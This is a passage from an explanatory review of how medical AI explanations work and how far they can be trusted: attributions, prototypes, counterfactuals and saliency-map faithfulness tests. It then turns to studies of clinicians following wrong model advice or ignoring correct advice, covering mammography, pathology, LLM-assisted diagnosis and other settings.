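- spiky edge: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (70 − 30)] = 25 points

The attributions add up to 60 points, the full difference between 10% and 70%. But on its own, size adds only 20 points and a spiky edge only 10. The other 30 points are added only when both features are present, and the formula assigns half of them to each. A different model, in which size always adds 35 points and a spiky edge always adds 25, would produce the same explanation for this patient.

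| Nodule | Risk in the first model | Risk in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Small, smooth | 10% | 10% |
| Large, smooth | 30% | 45% |
| Small, spiky | 20% | 35% |
| Large, spiky | 70% | 70% |
| Attributions for the large, spiky nodule | 35 and 25 points | 35 and 25 points |

This matters if the doctor looks again and decides that the edge is smooth. She would naturally subtract 25 points and get 45%, but the first model would give 30%.

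The numbers also depend on the starting point. Here it was a small, smooth nodule, but many programs start from the model's average output. If half of a clinic's nodules are large and, independently, half are spiky, the first model's average is 32.5%. The same nodule then gets attributions of about 21 and 16 points. Both pairs are correct, but a doctor has to know the starting point to interpret them.

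Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley formula is the only way to divide the score into one number per feature while meeting three reasonable conditions, including that the numbers add up to the output. The proof doesn't show that one number per feature describes the model adequately. The software also often assumes that features are independent. If large nodules are usually spiky, it then has to test the model on large, smooth nodules, which are rare in patients, and the model's output for them may be odd.

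### Similar cases, prototypes and named concepts

Some programs show the doctor past patients whose scans resemble the new one. A network turns each scan into a long list of numbers, and the program finds the stored scans with the closest lists. The doctor might see five nodules with their biopsy results, four of them cancer. She learns about real patients, but she doesn't see why the network gave their scans similar numbers, and the reason could be the make of scanner. If the hospital stored mainly nodules that surgeons had removed, four cancers out of five may also be a poor guide to an ordinary patient's risk.

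The similar cases shown with a score may have played no part in producing it. Most networks don't store past patients' records, so a separate search finds the similar ones. But in a nearest-neighbour model, which Hildt lists as explainable by design, the cases determine the score, because the model finds the most similar patients and counts how many had the disease.

A *prototype* is a typical example, or part of one, that a network compares with the new image as a step in its calculation. In the *This looks like that* design, the network compares patches of the image with patches from its training images and adds up the similarity scores. The doctor can see that the network matched the nodule's edge to the edge of a known cancer and how much this contributed to the result, but not why the network rated the two edges as alike.

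Other models first estimate *named concepts*, which are features that radiologists have words for, such as a spiky edge or flecks of calcium, and then calculate the diagnosis from those estimates. If the model gives a spiky edge a score of 0.9 but the doctor sees a smooth edge, she can correct the score and see how the diagnosis changes. But people have to label these features in many training images, and the list of features may omit something useful. If developers also let the model use other information from the image, the concepts explain only part of the result.

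### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is a change to the patient's data that would have changed the model's answer. The software searches for a small change that moves the score across a chosen limit. For the large, spiky nodule with a limit of 50%, it might report that the risk would have been 30% if the edge had been smooth. This is exactly true of the first model, and it corrects the mistake a reader could make from the attributions.

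Many counterfactuals are usually possible. A small nodule with the same spiky edge would also have fallen below the limit, at 20%, and a doctor who sees only the first result might think that size hardly mattered. Some changes make no medical sense, such as making a patient ten years younger while leaving his scarred lungs as they are. And a counterfactual describes the model, so changing the feature in the patient would not necessarily change the disease.

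### Confidence scores

A confidence score doesn't show why a model reached its answer. It can be the probability the model outputs, or the distance between the model's score and the threshold for flagging a finding. Another version compares the model's scores for an image and its mirror image, on the assumption that a sound answer should change little.

Confidence scores often work less well when a model moves to a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. With the cutoff for flagging a case set on NIH X-rays, the network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked patients with the condition above those without it fairly well, so the main fault was the cutoff. A doctor who saw only "not flagged, far below the cutoff" would have been badly misled.

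### Tests of faithfulness

An early problem in research on heat maps, also called saliency maps, was that some looked convincing but had little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. The second is to train a network on shuffled labels and check whether its maps differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

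Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps passed. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp, detailed maps, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without identifying what is in the picture. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depended on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. In any case, a pass shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, which is a minimal requirement.

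Researchers can also compare the maps with areas that radiologists have marked. Chapagai and colleagues did this for 520 findings on Stanford X-rays. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. Earlier studies had also found heat maps less accurate than radiologists at locating disease.

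However, a map that misses the disease may still be faithful, because the network may have used other parts of the image. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that identified the type of brain tumour correctly in 93.6% of scans. The brightest point of its map lay inside the tumour in only 27.2% of scans. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was 94.9%, and the brightest point lay inside the tumour 7.1% of the time. Earlier work on this dataset had shown that a program can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour, so these maps may accurately show that the network relied on those parts.

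Akter and colleagues also trained a version of the network to produce consistent maps when the image was flipped or cropped. Its maps peaked inside the tumour more often, in 36.0% of scans, but of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

These measures rely on altering the image. In a *deletion test*, researchers remove the areas that the map marks as most important and see how quickly the model's confidence falls. A faster fall indicates a more faithful map. The result can depend on what replaces the missing areas, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) with a model for breast MRI. When they painted patches black, the model's average confidence during the test was 0.347 if they followed the Grad-CAM map and 0.355 if they chose patches at random, so the map seemed almost worthless. When they made the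 network skip the patches instead, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512, and the map seemed informative. Black squares probably lower the network's confidence wherever they are, because it wasn't trained on scans that contain them. The model was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate one.

Faithfulness may also matter more for some patients than others. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, examined 1,345 mammogram views of breasts with cancer. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer 58% of the time in less dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones, partly because cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as tiny specks of calcium, which the maps located poorly. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. On a removal test, the maps did better than an uninformative map in 94% to 99% of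 views. So some of the maps that missed the cancer probably showed correctly that the classifier was using something else.

### When an explanation is evidence

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that tests of heat maps often include only images that the model classified correctly, or generate the map for the true diagnosis. A doctor doesn't know the true diagnosis, and she most needs help when the model makes a mistake. An explanation is evidence of whether the model is right only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong.

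Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor finds its explanation plausible for 90% of the right answers. How much a plausible explanation should change her confidence in an answer depends on how often wrong answers have one too.

| What the doctor sees | If 75% of wrong answers look plausible | If 30% of wrong answers look plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | 72 right, 15 wrong (83% right) | 72 right, 6 wrong (92% right) |
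| Implausible explanation | 8 right, 5 wrong (62% right) | 8 right, 14 wrong (36% right) |

In the first case, a plausible explanation should raise her confidence only from 80% to 83%. Her odds start at 4 to 1, and the explanation multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2. If wrong answers looked plausible as often as right ones, the ratio would be 1 and she should ignore the explanation.

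An implausible explanation should change her mind more than a plausible one, because it is rarer. But if 75% of wrong answers come with plausible explanations, an answer with an implausible one is still right 62% of the time, so she would usually be mistaken to reject it for that reason alone. If only 30% of wrong answers come with plausible explanations, an answer with an implausible one is right 36% of the time, and for a yes-or-no diagnosis the opposite answer is more likely to be right.

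Chapagai and colleagues come close to measuring these rates. They tested their two networks on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training images, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, and each network made 303,768 decisions in total. As a simple measure of plausibility, they calculated how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest compared with the rest of the image. At the training hospital and Stanford, this measure hardly distinguished right flags from wrong ones, if at all.

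In Hanoi, map concentration worked somewhat better for the convolutional network. Overall, 43.4% of the network's flags there were right, compared with 49.7% of the half with the most concentrated maps (a likelihood ratio of about 1.3) and 57.9% of the half in which the network was most confident (about 1.8). At the training hospital, however, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. A warning system adjusted there would therefore have warned against flags with concentrated maps in Hanoi, where they were more likely to be right.

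Concentration in the chest is a crude measure. No radiologists took part in this test, but they might spot errors that the calculation missed, because they would also ask whether the bright patch was in the right part of the lung for the diagnosis. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (Poudel and Veksler, 2026) gives some reason to hope so. In its tests on lung CT scans, whenever any of three networks was wrong, LIME mostly highlighted areas outside the lung, while for right answers it concentrated on the lung itself. But the reported accuracies imply only about 14 errors across the three networks, all on scans from one dataset. The networks' scores also agreed almost perfectly while their LIME maps had little in common, which could mean that they used different parts of the image or that LIME was unreliable.

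Like the model's score, this evidence is weaker when it overlaps with the doctor's own reading. If she has already mistaken a scar for pneumonia, a bright patch over the scar will look plausible to her, but the same scar may have misled the network too.

### Two arguments against post hoc explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors should not use current explanations to judge a model's advice about a single patient. A heat map shows where on a scan the model found its evidence, but the doctor has to guess what the evidence was. If the bright patch is over the lung, she is likely to assume the model saw what she would have looked for there. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults by studying many cases. To protect patients,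 they would rely on testing the model thoroughly in different groups of people.

A doctor can learn from testing how often a model is right, but not whether it is right about the patient in front of her. According to Hildt, supporters of explanation point out that if the model is completely opaque, she can only decide whether to rely on it. That is a reason to want reliable explanations, but it isn't evidence that current methods provide them.

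Explanations sometimes expose gross mistakes, but perhaps not often enough to catch most errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung, which should make a doctor suspicious. For the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, between 47% and 64% of flags were wrong, but fewer than 3% of flags at any site had maps that put less of their colour in the chest than an even spread would have. Even if every misplaced map had belonged to a wrong flag, looking for them would have caught only a small share of the wrong flags.

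Rudin (2019) objects to the whole practice in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. If a simple explanation matched a complex model exactly, a hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. A simple explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the doctor can't tell whether her patient's case is one of them. Rudin recommends models that people can follow without a separate explanation. With the invented nodule model, for instance, a doctor could read the four risks from the table and wouldn't need to divide 30 points between two features. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi (2026), make the same point about exact explanations in the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and call for experts to verify a model's performance.

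One answer to Rudin is that an incomplete explanation can still be correct. The counterfactual about the smooth edge leaves out most of the model, but what it includes is true. Her argument is strongest against explanations that replace the model with an approximation, such as those LIME produces.

Selvaraju and colleagues assumed that models which are easier to interpret are typically less accurate. Rudin disputes this, especially where the data consist of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. Her position is harder to defend for images, because no short formula can turn millions of pixels into a diagnosis, and even prototype models use a neural network to measure similarity.

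Fok and Weld cite studies that found no significant difference in people's decisions between models that are interpretable by design and opaque ones with post hoc explanations. A doctor may understand exactly how a formula produced a 70% estimate for a nodule and still not know whether the nodule is cancer.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check the answer. In their main example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the program also draws the path, she can follow it in a few seconds. How the program found the path makes no difference, so for a single decision they consider an explanation's faithfulness to how the program worked less important than whether it allows checking.

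The calculation for plausible explanations also shows why checking helps so much. If a program wrongly claims that there is a way through, the path it gives will almost never pass inspection. If 90% of right answers pass the check and only 1% of wrong ones do, the likelihood ratio is 90, and a pass raises confidence from 80% to 99.7%. A failed check doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. If the path runs into a wall, the program made a mistake, but there may still be another way through.

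Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies, most of them outside medicine. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those comparisons people did as well with just the advice and a confidence score. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. The five successes came from mazes and from trivia and other question-answering tasks.

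Some researchers count medical applications among the tasks in which explanations usually don't let people check a model's answer. This seems right for many diagnoses, though some findings are easier to check. If a model reports a broken rib and marks the place, a radiologist can enlarge that part of the image and look for the break. If she finds nothing there, the rib may still be broken somewhere else. If the model instead gives a nodule a 70% risk of cancer, citing its large size and spiky edge, she can check both features, but many nodules that have them are harmless. She needs a biopsy or a later scan to find out whether this one is cancer.

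## How experts follow wrong advice and ignore right advice

Few diagnoses are easy to check, so a doctor often has to accept or reject a model's advice without knowing whether it is right. Hospitals that leave the final decision to the doctor assume that she will catch the model's mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review a model's output effectively. In experiments, experts have abandoned correct judgements to follow wrong advice and kept wrong judgements after being shown the right answer.

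### Why wrong advice is hard to resist

*Anchoring* is the pull that an early piece of information exerts on later judgements. Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. By herself she would say 20%, but the screen shows the model's estimate of 40%. She starts from 40%, looks for reasons to go lower, and stops at 30%, the first figure that seems defensible. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure of this pull:

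weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

Here the weight is 10 / 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Moving towards advice is often sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is reasonable for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. It becomes a problem when bad advice moves the expert about as far as good advice does.

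A second opinion on the screen also gives an expert less reason to keep looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without software prompts. On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time when they had prompts, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. This is fairly direct evidence of reduced search, though it comes from few readers and a set of cases that the researchers had deliberately filled with errors.

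Time pressure should make both effects worse, because checking advice takes much longer than reading it. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, the average weight of advice, on a version of the measure bounded between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when the experts had a ten-second countdown.

Another proposed cause is *diffused responsibility*. People who share a task may each work less carefully because they expect the other to catch mistakes, and a doctor may treat software as such a colleague. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist at University Hospital Cologne, suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But responsibility could also make a doctor prefer to rely on herself, because software can't share the blame for a mistake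 and she may expect to bear all of it. Diffused responsibility has less direct evidence behind it than anchoring or reduced search.

Finally, a run of correct advice builds trust, which is reasonable up to a point. If a doctor doesn't know how accurate a program is and sees it get ten cases out of ten right, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that its next answer is right at 11 in 12, or 92%. She will trust it too much if later cases are harder and she doesn't notice. However, the evidence that such runs matter is mixed. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of diagnosis in Alzheimer's disease, reports an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect whether they accepted later ones.

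Several of these causes can operate in the same person. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their reading of a mammogram after seeing a model's output. The reasons were split fairly evenly among noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the model more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the model. A doctor who looks again and finds something has used the advice well, even if an accuracy table doesn't distinguish her from one who simply deferred to the model.

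### Wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is and what should happen next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

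| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect considerably, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could mean needless tests for healthy women. Readers also took less time per mammogram as the session went on, perhaps because of growing trust or just practice.

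The difference between the two columns is larger than the harm done by wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have categorised 60% of these mammograms correctly without any suggestion, right advice would have added about 20 percentage points and wrong advice would have removed about 40. If she would have categorised only 40% correctly, right advice would have added about 40 points and wrong advice would have removed about 20. The published results compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestion, so they don't show how much of the difference is harm.

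In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without software. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Correct ratings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to show that long experience fully protects against this error, and it didn't fully protect the experienced mammogram readers. Still, both experiments suggest that the least experienced doctors are most likely to accept a false alarm.

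### How a moderate shift can reverse a decision

Experts can also reach the wrong decision by moving only part of the way towards wrong advice. In the pathology study, 28 experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a real model. Half of the images in each round came with the countdown. About half of the model's results on these images were very accurate, and the others contained substantial errors.

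Laboratories need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test. The researchers used a limit of 25%, which applies to one kind of DNA sequencing, and counted a judgement as correct if it was on the same side of the limit as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the model, the expert switched from the side they had chosen alone to the model's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560, which is the study's headline figure.

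Yet the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when working alone to 11.7 with the model. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The two results are compatible. Suppose a sample contains 24% tumour cells, and the pathologist would estimate 16% alone, but the model estimates 36%. If she moves halfway towards the model's estimate, she reaches 26%. Her error drops from eight points to two, but her estimate is now over the limit, so she would send an unsuitable sample for testing.

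In a regression of the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the model's had a weight of 0.44. Under the time pressure of a countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Experts gave the model less weight when its estimate was poor, but they still gave it some. There were 19 wrong reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the countdown made them worse, raising their average error from 19.4 points to 27.8.

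The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the model was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start. Of the correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice, more than 7% were therefore reversed. But some of these reversals may have had little to do with the model. Pathologists are known to differ widely on this task, and the same pathologist might give a different answer after two weeks even without advice. The experts didn't make a second set of estimates without advice, so the study can't show how often that happens.

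Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their estimates when working alone, gave the model less weight. But those who were more confident while using the model tended to rely on it more, and confidence was higher on average with the model than without it. A doctor who feels certain after seeing the advice should therefore not take that feeling as a sign that she has checked it.

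### Errors planted in a language model's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who had been prepared for such mistakes. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors.

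Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Half of the second group's cases still came with sound advice, so the loss in the faulty cases was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

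Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result may show only that bad information leads to worse diagnoses. A doctor given a mistaken laboratory report will also diagnose worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. A lower score alone doesn't show that a doctor failed to check the advice, because she may have checked it and found the wrong diagnosis plausible.

The design of the trial supports the objection. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so it could not isolate automation bias. It also had no group without advice, so the 14-point gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If similar doctors would have scored 85% alone, harm from the wrong advice accounts for nearly all of the gap. If they would have scored 73%, the faulty advice did no net harm, and the gap is the benefit that the second group missed.

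Another trial gives a rough idea of which is more likely. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which also gave LLM-trained doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes for up to six cases, the group without a language model scored 42.6%. If the physicians Qazi and colleagues recruited would have scored the same without a model, then even those who received planted errors in half their cases did much better than they would have without one. But this comparison is weak, because the doctors, cases and grading may have differed between the trials.

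Some evidence also suggests that doctors respond to wrong advice in much the same way whether they think it comes from an AI system or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This appears to be the experiment in *Do as AI say* (2021), which used eight cases in a web-based tool and had a sample weighted towards less experienced physicians.

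So the objection is largely right about what the trial proves. The planted errors are just as harmful to a patient either way, but the objection does affect the remedy. If doctors are bad at detecting wrong information in hard cases, a warning about machines will help less than a more accurate model or an easier way to check. The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases to test whether a prompt to scrutinise the advice could help.

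### When outcomes contradict the advice

Doctors often learn later what happened to their patients, and this might correct their trust in a model. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients who had an invented disease with a new, unproven drug. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

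In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
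|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and they finished the session believing the labels were right. Their own decisions helped produce misleading evidence. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a typical physician would see about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive recover, compared with 14 of the others. Fewer of the others recovered because she withheld an effective drug from nearly half of them. Anyone who compared overall recoveries would conclude that the label was right. She could find the error only by comparing the treated patients, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

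Even then, the evidence about the labels was weak. If a drug works equally well in two groups, a physician who treats 27 patients in one and 17 in the other will still see recovery rates at least 14 points apart about a third of the time. The average ratings differed by 18.5 points. Someone who began with good reason to trust the labels could reasonably have kept some of that trust after one session. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the system might have been appropriate for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and are trained to follow established classifications. Nothing in the instructions indicated whether anyone had validated the system.

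The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Since 70% of untreated patients recovered, no drug could have raised the recovery rate by more than 30 points, yet the average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2. Some physicians may have reported the 70% recovery rate among treated patients without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That would still be a mistake about whether the drug worked, and a familiar one, since people tend to connect a treatment with recovery when both are common.

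The experiments had no group without labels, and participants had only the label and the outcomes to go on. A real doctor would also know the patient's history and could ask colleagues. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients. Asking doctors whether they trust a model may therefore be a poor way to predict who will follow its mistakes.

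In a hospital, a model's advice affects which outcomes doctors see. If the model classifies a nodule as harmless and the doctor sends the patient home, nobody takes a biopsy, and a missed cancer may not appear for months. If the model recommends a biopsy and the doctor orders one, the result arrives within days. The doctor therefore learns about the model's false alarms much sooner than about the cancers it missed.

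### Doctors who leave good advice unused

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also rejected about a fifth of the software's correct suggestions and chose a different category. The rate was 18% for the very experienced readers and 20% for the inexperienced, so ignoring the software altogether does not explain why the very experienced readers followed fewer wrong suggestions. The pathologists also seemed reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the model was right.

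The best-known evidence that experts leave good advice unused is a randomised trial from late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in addition to their usual reference sources. The group with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92% on the same cases.

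Sánchez points out that the trial did not test whether the physicians saw the right answers and dismissed them. The researchers suggested that some physicians may have held on to their first diagnosis, and that some may have asked the model poor questions. A doctor who asks about a single symptom never receives the advice that GPT-4 would have given after reading the whole case, so she can't have rejected it. The grading may also have affected the scores, because it gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does thoroughly and a doctor with limited time may not.

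Later results have been more encouraging. In the Pakistani trial with trained doctors, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, doctors with a language model averaged 71.4%, and those without one averaged 42.6%. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. On these raw figures, doctors with the model closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model, compared with about 11% in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

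Training may explain some of the improvement, but all the doctors in the later trial had it, including those without the model, so the trial can't show how much it helped. These doctors also started from a much lower score and had more to gain. Doctors who find a case hard may be readier to accept help than those who score 74% alone, who will often have their own diagnosis to defend. In both trials, the assisted doctors would have scored higher by submitting the model's answers. As models improve, doctors lose more by rejecting good advice, and the 2023 result can't show how they would do with a current model.

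Psychologists call one form of under-reliance *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People are often less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a human's, even when the machine makes fewer of them. But some experiments have found the opposite preference, *algorithm appreciation*. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically give another person's advice a weight of about 0.3, which is less than the pathologists gave the model. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave a model only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence of its quality deserved.

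A doctor may underrate a good model, even if she has no dislike of machines, because she judges it by how often it agrees with her. In the invented example of 100 scans, the doctor and the model disagreed on 31. If she assumes she was right each time, she will think the model made 31 mistakes, when it made only ten. She will think the more accurate model is unreliable until she learns the true diagnoses. A doctor with worse judgement will see more apparent errors in a good model and may trust it less.

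In surveys, doctors usually say they would keep their own view if they disagreed with a model. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes, found 18 studies in which between 64% and 86% of respondents would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague in that situation. Asking a colleague is not really ignoring the model's advice, since it brings in a third opinion. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* surveyed future doctors about a conflict between a physician and an algorithm described as well tested and accurate. Of 833 students, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

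These answers look very different from the behaviour of the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. One reason may be that the surveys describe an open conflict between two firm opinions. In an experiment, and probably on a ward, an unsure doctor often sees the advice before she has formed a firm opinion, so she experiences no conflict. In interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, some physicians who had tried a decision-support system used its recommendation as a starting point, while many preferred to finish their own assessment first. When they could no longer follow the system's reasons, they often went back to their own judgement, which protects them from wrong advice but also makes them miss the benefit of correct advice.

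### Child-welfare screeners and a judge

In ordinary work, experts face consequences that written cases can't reproduce, and they often have information the model lacks. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how these conditions affect reliance on wrong advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff of a child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. To help them decide, a model gives each report a risk score based on administrative records. Because of the fault, the screen sometimes showed a miscalculated score.

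After the county introduced the model, the screeners' decisions moved closer to its scores. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A likely reason is that they also had the caller's account of what had happened, so their evidence only partly overlapped with the model's and they had some means of recognising a bad score. A radiologist who sees only the image that the model saw has less evidence to check its advice against.

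*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides on what terms an arrested person may go free before trial. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received scores for the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Overall, the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions.

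A small average effect could mean that the judge ignored the scores or would have made the same decisions without them. The scores may also have changed decisions in opposite directions, which would offset each other in the average. The researchers found some tentative evidence that the scores led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as high risk. Court records cannot always show whether the judge or the score was right, because a person who stays in jail until trial has no opportunity to miss a hearing.

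## Whether heat maps, similar cases and feature lists help experts judge better

An explanation could improve an expert's decisions by leading her to accept more correct advice or reject more wrong advice. To test for either effect, researchers have to compare people who see advice with an explanation to people who see the same advice without one, and report the results for correct and wrong advice separately. Some studies instead compare explained advice with no advice at all, which attributes the effect of the advice itself to the explanation.

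### A heat map that exposed a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying the body with enough oxygen. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Six of the cases came with a model's ratings of how likely these diagnoses were. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw a heat map with the ratings and 231 saw the ratings alone.

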